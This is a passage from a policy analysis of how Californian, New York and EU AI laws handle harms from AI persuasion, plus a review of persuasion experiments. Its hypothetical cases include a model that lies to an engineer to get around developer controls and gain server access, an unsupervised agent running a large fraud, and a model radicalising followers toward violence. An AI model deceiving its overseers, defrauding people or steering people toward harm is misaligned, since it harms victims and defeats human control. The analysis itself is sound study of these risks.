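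The clause also distinguishes the doctor from the swindler, even when their messages are similar, because only the swindler is stealing. A law that covers the theft does not have to restrict the doctor, the teacher or the political volunteer, and their use of a persuasive model creates no extra work for the developer. This is the best answer any of the three positions has to the problem that useful and harmful persuasion look alike.

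These arguments support having a criminal-conduct clause more than they support the specific clause California enacted. SB 1047's final version also relied on existing crimes, needed no persuasion threshold and applied regardless of method, but it covered many more crimes. The enacted clause's narrower list seems to be more a result of bargaining than of principle.

### Free speech

The First Amendment's limits on restricting speech give American lawmakers another reason for caution, though this too is an inference about their motives. When a law targets speech for its content, courts usually require the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

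Persuasion is one of the main things the First Amendment protects. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting drug companies' use of doctors' prescription records to target their marketing. Vermont feared that the marketing led doctors to choose expensive drugs. The Court held that a state may not restrict speech because it finds it too persuasive. A law requiring chatbots to be less convincing about politics would face the same objection, and personalised political persuasion is much like the drug companies' marketing.

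A rule limited to manipulation would be somewhat safer, but a lot of manipulation is lawful speech. Politicians appeal to fear, charities to guilt and advertisers to the wish to fit in. Even lying is often legal. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Justice Kennedy wrote in the main opinion that the government may still punish lies told to obtain money or other valuable benefits.

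This exception closely matches SB 53. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, extortion or soliciting a specific crime, so a clause tied to such crimes covers hardly any speech that a court would protect. For the same reason, lawmakers could have kept solicitation on the list without much constitutional risk.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, a broader law that restricted deceptive AI-made content about elections. Within weeks, a federal judge blocked most of it as a likely violation of the First Amendment. SB 53's drafters would have known about that case when they wrote their bill the following year, but this does not prove that it influenced them.

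Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. But even if a model has no rights, the company that trains it might, and its users have a right to receive information. Lawmakers therefore can't safely assume that regulating a chatbot's output avoids First Amendment problems.

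The free-speech argument is strongest against limits on what a model may say and weaker against a duty to test, since a company can measure how persuasive its model is without suppressing any messages. But a duty to assess and report can also conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make companies speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court continued to block a California requirement that online companies report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions on controversial subjects and pushing them to censor.

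A persuasion rule could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring companies to disclose only plain, uncontroversial facts about their products, since courts are more tolerant of such laws. "In our test, 12% of volunteers changed their minds after talking to the model" is such a fact, or close to one. A company would have a much better case against the state if the state required it to list which of its model's political arguments were harmful.

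## Which harms from AI persuasion the criminal-conduct clauses catch

Whether a law covers AI persuasion often depends on small details, such as whether anyone was watching the model. The five invented cases below vary those details. A law "covers" a case if it would require a developer to treat the case as one of the law's severe risks when the developer foresees it, or to report it after it happens.

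SB 1047 never took effect, but its final text shows what a broader clause would have covered. New York copied California's definitions, so its RAISE Act covers the same harms as SB 53.

### An unsupervised fraud

Suppose a small firm tells an AI agent to sell shares in a property fund and then stops checking on the agent. Over six months, the agent cites rental income that does not exist and gets 400,000 people to pay $3,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion.

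No human supervised the model, and a person who did what it did would be guilty of theft by false pretense. The loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The only doubt is whether 400,000 small thefts are "a single incident", as the bill requires. SB 1047's crime clause had no such requirement, and its threshold was only $500 million. The European code also covers the fraud, as deception aimed at a large population, but developers choose their own scenarios and might test only for election interference.

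Suppose a gang of ten people runs the same fraud. At more than 2,000 victims a day, they could not read most of the conversations, so the model would probably still meet SB 1047's condition that it act with "limited" human oversight. But the gang would choose the targets and rewrite any script that stopped working. That looks like meaningful supervision, which would put the fraud outside SB 53, even though the victims would lose just as much money.

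### A lawful election campaign

Suppose the political consultancy from the earlier example breaks no law. Its model makes accurate arguments to two million voters and changes enough votes to decide the election.

The campaign directs the model, and nobody commits a crime, dies or loses property, so the case meets almost none of the conditions in the American clauses. SB 1047's catch-all would not have covered it either, because an election result is not in itself a grave harm to public safety.

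Only the European code plausibly covers the campaign, and a developer could still argue that accurate arguments do not distort anything. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of pro-democracy groups, welcomed the code's reference to democratic processes but called its wording "too vague to capture the depth and complexity of risks".

### An engineer who grants access

If a model working inside its developer's own systems asks an engineer for access to more servers and the engineer agrees, it is hard to name a crime, because the engineer has the authority to grant access and nobody has lost anything yet.

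SB 53's incident-reporting rule is more useful than its crime clause. The developer must report the incident if the model lied about why it needed the servers in order to get around the developer's controls, and this materially increased catastrophic risk. But there is no deception to report if the model gave its real reasons and the engineer should have refused.

California's SB 1047 would have defined a safety incident to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" or a critical failure of administrative controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Neither would have required the model to lie, so an engineer's approval of something that company rules prohibited could have counted as such a failure even if the model had been honest.

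The European code covers the case mainly under loss of control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also lists abilities "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Developers must consider these sources for every risk, so honest persuasion of an engineer is relevant even if the engineer is not a high-stakes decision-maker.

### Followers who turn violent

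A model that nobody supervises builds a following online and persuades a dozen followers to attack a public meeting, where they kill 60 people.

SB 1047 expressly included soliciting a crime, and 60 deaths would very likely have counted as "mass casualties", a term the bill left undefined. Under SB 53, the death toll is just high enough and the attack is clearly one incident, but it is unclear whether the model has committed murder when its followers did the killing. If the followers had killed 60 people in separate attacks over a year, SB 53 probably would not apply.

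The European definition of harmful manipulation refers to large populations, so it fits a group of a dozen followers poorly. But the code gives radicalising content as one of the examples developers must draw on when they list possible risks. It also treats the ability of a few people to do disproportionate damage as a sign that a risk is systemic.

### A companion that users cannot leave

Five million people use a companion app whose model flatters them and makes them feel guilty for logging off. Over two years, many of them lose touch with friends and sleep badly.

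The total harm may be very large, but it builds slowly from small harms to individuals, none of which is obviously a crime. Even suicides might not bring the case under SB 53, because California treats deliberately encouraging suicide as a separate crime from murder, and more than 50 deaths over two years would not be one incident. SB 1047 covered any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, so it could have applied if enough people had died.

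The European code lists public mental health among its examples, but a systemic risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A developer could point out that much simpler models already make people dependent, and conclude that the risk does not qualify.

| Case | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | European code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
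| Unsupervised fraud of $1.2 billion | Yes | Only if the thefts are one incident | As SB 53 | Yes |
| Lawful election campaign | No | No | No | Probably, unless accurate arguments are not "distortion" |
| Engineer who grants access | Yes, as an incident, if it raised the risk of critical harm | Yes, as an incident, if the model used deception and catastrophic risk rose | As SB 53 | Yes, as loss of control |
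| Followers who kill 60 people | Very likely | Probably, if it is one attack | As SB 53 | Possibly, as radicalising content |
| Companion that makes users dependent | No, unless it led to mass deaths through a crime | No | No | Only if the developer judges the risk systemic |

### When many small frauds are one incident

The property fraud could count as one incident because one model carried out one plan. California's theft law offers some support, since prosecutors may add up related thefts committed under a single intention and plan and charge them as one larger theft. SB 53 also describes the incident as involving a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can last for months.

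The bill's history, however, suggests that it may not cover long frauds. Lawmakers deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft, which is set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and courts often assume that legislators delete words for a reason. The committee does not mention the deletion in its September list of changes, so it is unclear whether lawmakers wanted to exclude long frauds or only to shorten the sentence.

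SB 1047 raised fewer problems of this sort because its clause covered damage "resulting from" a model's conduct, without limiting it to one event. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* summarised the threshold as $500 million in damage from "related incidents". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as first passed, had a $1 billion threshold but also did not require the damage to come from a single incident.

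Under SB 53, whether a fraud counts as one incident could depend on how the money is taken. If an AI agent kept everyone's savings on a fake trading platform and emptied all the accounts in one night, the developer could hardly deny that this was one incident. The developer would have a much better argument for separate incidents if the agent took the same amount through 400,000 romance scams. The clause therefore seems to fit sudden losses best, although persuasion matters most in slow frauds.

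A cautious developer would not rely on this distinction. Nobody knows before release whether a fraud will be gradual or sudden, and a model that could carry out the gradual kind could probably carry out the sudden kind too.

### Whether a model can have a guilty mind

Theft by false pretense requires an intention to deceive. Under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, developers were to assume that the necessary mental state was present. SB 53 has no such instruction, so it is unclear how to apply the intent requirement to a model.

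A court could infer the model's intention from its behaviour, as it does with people. If the agent's records showed that it had looked up the property fund's real income and then quoted a higher figure, or had given each victim a different figure, most people would call the same conduct deliberate in a human. The case would be much less clear if the agent had made up one figure early on and kept repeating it, because models often invent facts without any apparent plan to deceive.

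Replays of the Mythos 5 incident show how confusing the evidence can be. The model often wrote that its target was not a real person. A human who sincerely believed this might have a defence, but the model kept attacking when it had evidence that the target was real.

The European code also compares models with humans, without requiring proof of intent. The European Commission lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can create systemic risk, and defines it partly as acting "without reasonable regard to legal duties" that a person in a similar situation would have. A tester can check whether a model takes the law into account without deciding whether the model meant to break it.

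The mental element matters more after a disaster than before a release. Before a release, the developer has to consider what the model could foreseeably do, and if the model could run a $1 billion fraud at all, some versions of that fraud would involve deliberate lies. After a loss, the developer has to decide whether what the model did amounted to theft, because that affects whether there is an incident to report.

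### When a person makes the final choice

Persuasion does harm through another person's decision. Criminal law usually treats an adult's free and informed choice as the cause of what follows, so the followers who attacked the meeting are responsible for the killings. If their choice also meant that the model did not count as a cause of the deaths, the clauses would cover very little persuasion.

The law has two ways to hold a person responsible for a crime that someone else carries out. The first applies when the person who carries it out has been deceived. If a nurse injects a patient with poison because someone said it was medicine, the person who lied is the killer, because the nurse did not know what the syringe contained. This rule does not apply to the followers, who knew what they were doing. But California's rule on people who encourage a crime applies even when the attacker chose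 freely, so SB 53 probably covers the attack.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has used similar reasoning about a real chatbot. In April 2026, he opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He alleged that ChatGPT had told the gunman which ammunition fitted which gun, and when and where he would find more people on campus. According to FOX 13 News, Florida law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal offender. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility, according to Fortune (2026).

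Uthmeier described practical help rather than persuasion, and the death toll was far below SB 53's threshold. His comparison also leaves out the mental element, since a person who answered the same questions without suspecting an attack would not be guilty of murder. Uthmeier acknowledged that ChatGPT is not a person, and is investigating whether the company is criminally responsible. That question does not arise under SB 53, which uses the comparison with a human only to define which risks developers must manage.

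The first version of New York's RAISE Act directly addressed harm that a person chose to inflict. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it. The person's conduct also had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and one that better design, security or safety procedures could have prevented. This standard could easily have covered a developer whose own tests had shown the model urging people to commit violence, but probably not one whose model had never done anything similar.

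The New York State Legislature left this test out of the final act and kept only a provision that large developers may still argue that someone else was responsible. Under both SB 53 and the final act, the model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, so a human choice that also led to the harm does not automatically excuse the developer. But neither law specifies how much contribution is enough when the model supplied only words.

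### The dispute over deepfakes

SB 1047's broad wording would have avoided some of these gaps, but it also left room for disagreement about what the bill covered. In 2024, users of an online forum argued about whether it would apply to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. One asked how it would treat deepfake pornography and fraud with cloned voices.

Another user replied that emotional harm could never count, however widespread. The bill, they said, required either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or conduct by a largely unsupervised model that led to death, injury or property loss. This reply overlooked the bill's catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security". A third user doubted that a court would consider deepfakes comparable to mass casualties, and offered to bet on it at two to one.

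They also disagreed about whether the exclusion for publicly accessible information would apply. One side argued that it would, because free image generators could already make deepfakes. The other pointed out that a new fake image of a particular person is not information anyone could already have found.

A critic of the bill imagined a governor who sees a misleading political image and tries to use the catch-all to shut down the model that made it. A supporter was confident that the courts would stop this. The critic expected most of the damage to happen without any court case, because official guidance and legal uncertainty would lead companies to censor their models.

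Those who doubted that SB 1047 covered deepfakes had the better reading of the text. Courts usually interpret a catch-all in light of the items listed before it, which here involved mass casualties or $500 million in damage. California's lawmakers also addressed deepfakes in a separate law. Fortune (2024) reported that September that the new law required large platforms to block materially deceptive election content as voting approached. Lawmakers would hardly have needed it if they had thought SB 1047 already covered such content. A federal judge ruled against that law in 2025.

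Even so, the critic had a point about uncertainty. Careful readers could not agree on a fairly easy case, and a company's lawyers would have had to advise on much harder ones, such as an AI adviser that talks generals into a coup. SB 53 lists only four crimes, which makes such disagreements much less likely, but it leaves out the coup unless the developer can connect it to one of those crimes or to a loss of control.

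### The ordinary laws that still apply

A case that falls outside these clauses may still be illegal under other laws. The gang that ran the property fraud would be guilty of fraud, whatever software it used. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have similar consumer protection laws. The EU bans misleading and aggressive sales practices as well as the manipulative AI practices in Article 5. New York's RAISE Act adds to the duties in other laws, so a developer that complies with it must still follow those laws.

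Victims can also sue for negligence. Mowshowitz argues that even without SB 1047, a company would probably lose in court if it failed to take reasonable care and caused a disaster as large as those the bill covered, and it might have to pay punitive damages. He thinks the main difference is that the bill would have required developers to publish a safety plan in advance, which a court could use to judge whether they had been careful.

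Companion apps increasingly have rules of their own. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) groups state bills on companion chatbots separately from those on the most powerful models. California's SB 243, signed two weeks after SB 53, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Unlike SB 53, such laws can cover an app that runs on a small, cheap model.

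Most of these laws apply after someone has been hurt and realised it. The 400,000 investors could sue the firm that set up the agent, but the firm is unlikely to have $1.2 billion. The model's developer might, but the investors would have to show that it had been careless. If the developer had never tested how well the model could deceive people, the investors might have little evidence of what it should have known.

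### A defect or a proper limit

Of the five cases, large autonomous fraud fits the American crime clauses best, though whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover it depends on what "a single incident" means. The lawful campaign falls outside all three American texts, and so does the companion app unless it leads to deaths. SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably don't cover the gang's fraud either, because humans directed it. The European code covers the campaign and the gang's fraud much better, but a developer could still decide that slow dependence is not a systemic risk.

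On one reading, the American laws have a serious defect, because comparing a model with a human ignores scale. Lawmakers had no reason to criminalize canvassing, since a canvasser who talks to 20 voters in an evening threatens no one. A model can have the same conversation with two million voters, and those conversations still fall outside the clause because each would be legal for a human. These laws also give the developer no reason to measure the effect in advance, though it may be the only party that could.

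This limit can also be read as a proper one. Elections are contests of persuasion, and a campaign that wins with accurate arguments has done nothing wrong. If developers had to report a model's political success as a potential catastrophe, officials would have a reason to examine whichever side had used AI more effectively. Laws on companion chatbots can deal with dependence without treating it as comparable to a biological attack.

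The second reading is convincing for the lawful campaign but not for the gang. Nobody has a right to commit fraud, and a developer could test for the necessary skills without judging anyone's politics. SB 53 requires large developers to assess whether their models could help a terrorist build a biological weapon, even though the police can prosecute the terrorist, so it would not be enough for a defender of the autonomy condition to reply that the police can prosecute the gang.

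## How persuasive AI is in experiments and in the world

How much the gaps in these laws matter depends on how persuasive AI is. In experiments, AI models now beat skilled humans at changing people's minds in short text conversations, but researchers have found little sign of comparable effects in elections or on social media.

### AI against champion debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group, who had chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and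 adjusted for each person's starting opinion.

Most of the human persuaders, all but the untrained members of the public, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers, who raise money for a living, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

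| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

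The fourth experiment tested whether people could also be persuaded to donate money. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence, roughly three times as much. Linch thinks the paper overstates this result because people may decide differently about fractions of a pound than about ordinary donations.

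The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys, and the human debaters were strangers to them. The experiments did not compare AI with someone the participants already trusted, such as a doctor or a friend, who might be much more persuasive.

### Speed and the number of facts

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this advantage mattered by helping the debaters and, separately, slowing the AI down.

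For the first test, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable facts per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily have been due to chance. The AI was still about four points ahead.

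The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The most likely reason is that a slower AI presents fewer facts. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But 13 is a small number of groups, and limiting an AI's speed and length changes more than how many facts it presents. The limits also made the AI seem less understanding and less enjoyable to talk to, although those ratings fell only about half as much as the ratings of its arguments.

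If this explanation is right, the advantage may be smaller in speech, since even a fast model has to talk at a pace people can follow. There may also be a limit to how much the advantage can grow in text, because a future model could produce 300 claims in 14 minutes but nobody would read them all. To become much more persuasive than today's models, a future model would probably have to choose better facts or persuade in some other way.

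### Training, instructions and personalisation

In a larger set of experiments, the UK's AI Security Institute compared different ways of making a model persuasive. It tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. The results appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*.

On average, a conversation shifted opinion by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. According to Simon, that shift was 41% to 52% larger than the shift from a single written message, depending on the model. Conversation probably helps because the model can answer the objections a person raises, whereas the writer of a leaflet has to guess them.

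Larger models were more persuasive, but the way developers trained and instructed them mattered more. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. Instructing the model to provide a lot of information worked best. Personalisation added little, though many people have feared it since the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns.

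If training affects persuasiveness more than size does, laws that apply only to models above a certain size or computing threshold could miss some persuasive models. A political consultancy could take a smaller model and train it on records of which messages had changed people's minds. The original model's developer might have tested it thoroughly before then and not found it unusually persuasive.

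The weak result for personalisation is reassuring about campaigns that know only a voter's age and party. But it doesn't show how persuasive a model would be after talking to someone every day for a year and learning their fears.

### Whether the facts are true

The *Science* study found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This weakens the case for treating persuasion by facts as rational persuasion, which most people would not want to restrict.

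Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate. Participants could hardly tell how accurate their persuader was. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' belief that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones.

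Even an accurate model might not persuade people rationally, because they need time to examine its reasons. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them, and the number of arguments may itself make a case look strong. Yet many users want long, detailed answers from a chatbot.

But AI can also persuade people with accurate claims. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and rated 99% of them true. The study had no human persuaders for comparison, as Linch points out, but earlier attempts to change such beliefs had been far less effective.

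A developer could therefore require accuracy without making its model useless for honest persuasion. This rule would mainly weaken arguments for false conclusions, and would do much less to stop a model from selecting true facts to favour one side.

### Voters and older models

Most of these experiments concern policies that people may not have thought about much. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland by randomly assigning voters to talk to a model that supported one of the leading candidates.

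In the American experiment, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Tadepalli says the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

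The gap between countries matters as much as the comparison with advertising. By the autumn of 2024, Americans had heard about Trump for nearly a decade, so a chatbot could tell them little new. An AI campaign may have more influence over a referendum on an obscure tax, or a local election in which few voters know the candidates, than over a presidential race.

The models again relied heavily on facts and evidence. In all three countries, the models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported their opponents. A company could give its model the same instruction for both sides and still mislead one group of voters more than the other.

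Older models were less persuasive. In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues pooled the results of seven studies in a meta-analysis and found no significant overall difference between AI and human persuaders. According to Tadepalli, the results depended mainly on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

Since then, models have clearly pulled ahead in experiments. But the newer studies also use live conversation and instructions that encourage the models to include many facts, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves. That makes it hard to predict the next few years from the trend between the older and newer studies.

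### Getting people to act

People give up nothing by changing a survey answer, so UK AISI also studies what AI can get them to do. In a December 2026 overview, the institute describes two years of research with dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants.

One of these projects, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), recruited 14,779 British adults. An AI model tried to persuade each person in the main group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

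A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects for a short conversation, but signing a petition is much easier than changing one's vote, let alone committing a crime.

More surprisingly, the models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18, which could also be chance. With so few groups, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship, but the ranking of strategies also suggests that the link is weak. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to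 get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Signing rose by 23.7 points with a mixture of all the strategies, which included helping people plan when and how they would act and asking for small commitments before larger ones.

Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already did.

That is useful to extremist recruiters, who do not need to convert the average citizen if they can find people who already sympathise and persuade a few of them to act. The study does not show that this would work for violence, which demands far more of people than a signature. But it suggests that opinion polls could miss one way AI might do harm, because sympathisers can start to act without changing their opinions.

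### Experts who follow their AI agent

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, but Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial with 50 professional analysts, who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to analyse data.

The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend a subsidised advice service to all its farms or close it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The analysts had to make four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, and then a recommendation. Each time, a coin flip had decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip.

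In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that the analysts chose the agent's option on the technical questions 86% of the time, compared with 50% if they had ignored the agent. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. The agent's preference for a recommendation made it 17 percentage points more likely, but a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the preference had no effect. The agent may have had more influence through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, its randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

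Few analysts seemed to realise how much the agent had influenced them. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Following the agent was mostly sensible. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Both options were defensible, so the analysts who accepted the agent's advice were not making mistakes. They also had little reason to argue, because the cooperative was imaginary.

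If thousands of experts relied on the same model, and it always favoured one of two reasonable methods, their studies would appear to confirm one another when the experts had all taken the same advice. The same problem could affect people who check whether AI is safe. An agent could present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own, but either would slow down some of the work that makes the agent useful.

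People without such expertise can do worse when the advice is wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on an experiment by researchers at French and Italian universities. With AI advice, participants' accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%.

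### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their opinion experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

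A critic of regulating persuasion could use this as evidence that the damage repairs itself. One conversation rarely changes a person's politics for good.

But many harmful decisions need only a short-lived change of mind. A chatbot that persuades someone the day before an election can change their vote even if the effect later fades, and a pensioner who is persuaded to transfer their savings may regret it the next morning but be unable to get the money back. An AI that talks to someone every day could also renew the effect before it fades. None of the experiments tested this, although many people now use chatbots daily.

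### Little sign of it in elections

Tadepalli found no evidence that AI was as persuasive in the American midterm elections of November 2026 as it is in the laboratory, although campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. About 90% of that spending was on the Republican side, so if the advertisements had won many people over late in the campaign, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, they lost badly, and the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

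This evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiments found that conversation makes AI unusually persuasive, but an AI-generated video is still an advertisement. Many other things also move an election by four points.

A few campaigns did use chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is much closer to the experiments. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more.

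The political consultancy in the earlier example won an election by changing 60,000 votes, 3% of the two million people its model talked to. If it had instead contacted two million people at that 1.7% reply rate, it would have had only 34,000 conversations, too few to change 60,000 votes even if everyone who replied switched sides. To hold two million conversations, it would have to contact about 118 million people.

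Foreign influence operations have not done much better. OpenAI's first report on the subject described five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report covers models from 2024 or earlier, so it is weaker evidence of what an intelligence service could do now.

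Linch gives more weight to this lack of visible influence than to the experiments, though with moderate uncertainty. Exceptions include a covert experiment on a Reddit forum, where AI accounts with invented life stories apparently changed many people's minds. But members of that forum post their opinions to have them challenged, so the accounts did not have to compete for attention in the usual way.

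### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that attention is scarce. Researchers pay people to read what the model writes, whereas a campaign has to interrupt them. People who agree to take part may also hold their opinions less firmly than those who would refuse to talk to a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be hard to get people to engage with AI on this scale outside a paid survey.

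Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Persuading 60,000 voters would therefore cost between $2.9 million and $4.5 million instead of $6 million. That is a worthwhile saving for a campaign, although producing the message was never the main expense.

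The stakes were also lower in the experiments, where people gave away pennies or moved a slider. People may resist persuasion much more when a decision affects their savings or friendships. That could explain the smaller effect on American voters, but the effect could also be smaller because they had already heard all the arguments.

Rival messages may also cancel out. In an experiment only one side speaks, but in an election the other side can reply with an equally persuasive model, leaving voters roughly where they started. This is plausible for future campaigns, but it does not explain the midterms very well, because one party did nearly all the spending on AI advertisements. It also does not apply to romance scams, where the victim hears from only one side.

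Campaigns may have been slow to adopt the technology. Only a few used chatbots in 2026, and most political consultants know far more about buying ads than about running thousands of conversations. If that is the main reason, the gap will shrink as they learn. But influence operations have used AI since at least 2024 with little success, so experience alone may not be enough.

Finally, some effects may go undetected. A campaign that changed one vote in 200 could decide a close race, but no poll could reliably detect it. People outside an AI company also do not see most of what its chatbot tells users. Tech Digest reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of "reality distortion" in about one in 1,300. That is rare, but at the same rate, 100 million conversations would include about 77,000 such cases. Anthropic was looking for signs of excessive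 AI influence, so the figure does not show how many people ended up believing something false.

People can explain away any lack of evidence by saying that the effects went undetected. A campaign could test for such effects by choosing at random which voters its chatbot contacts, then surveying both the voters it contacted and those it didn't, including people who never replied to the chatbot. Campaigns have little reason to publish the results, but a regulator or a university could fund such a trial. Until one does, the reasonable conclusion is that AI has not swung elections by large amounts, though it may have had small effects.

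### Which dangers the evidence supports

The first two steps in Linch's case for worrying about persuasion are that AI is already within the human range and that it could soon go far beyond the best humans. The experiments firmly support the first but offer less support for the second. A five-point lead over debaters is large for an experiment, but a model with that lead is still far from being able to talk almost anyone into anything.

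The field evidence weakens the case for treating mass political persuasion as an urgent catastrophic risk. It is also a better reason for dropping persuasion than any OpenAI gave in its 2025 framework.

Fraud is different because a scammer can profit even if very few people respond. A gang that contacted two million people and got 34,000 replies would make $3.4 million if only 1% of those who replied lost $10,000 each. The experiments with debaters and the midterm results don't show how often people would lose money this way.

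The Anthropic trial is more relevant to AI that people already work with, which does not have to compete for their attention. The analysts had asked for the agent's help, read what it wrote and mostly accepted its preferences, even though a coin flip had decided them. An engineer who relies on a model to judge whether the next model is safe is in much the same position. However, the trial is small, and it does not show that a human colleague would have had less influence.

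## Why persuasion risk is hard to measure before release

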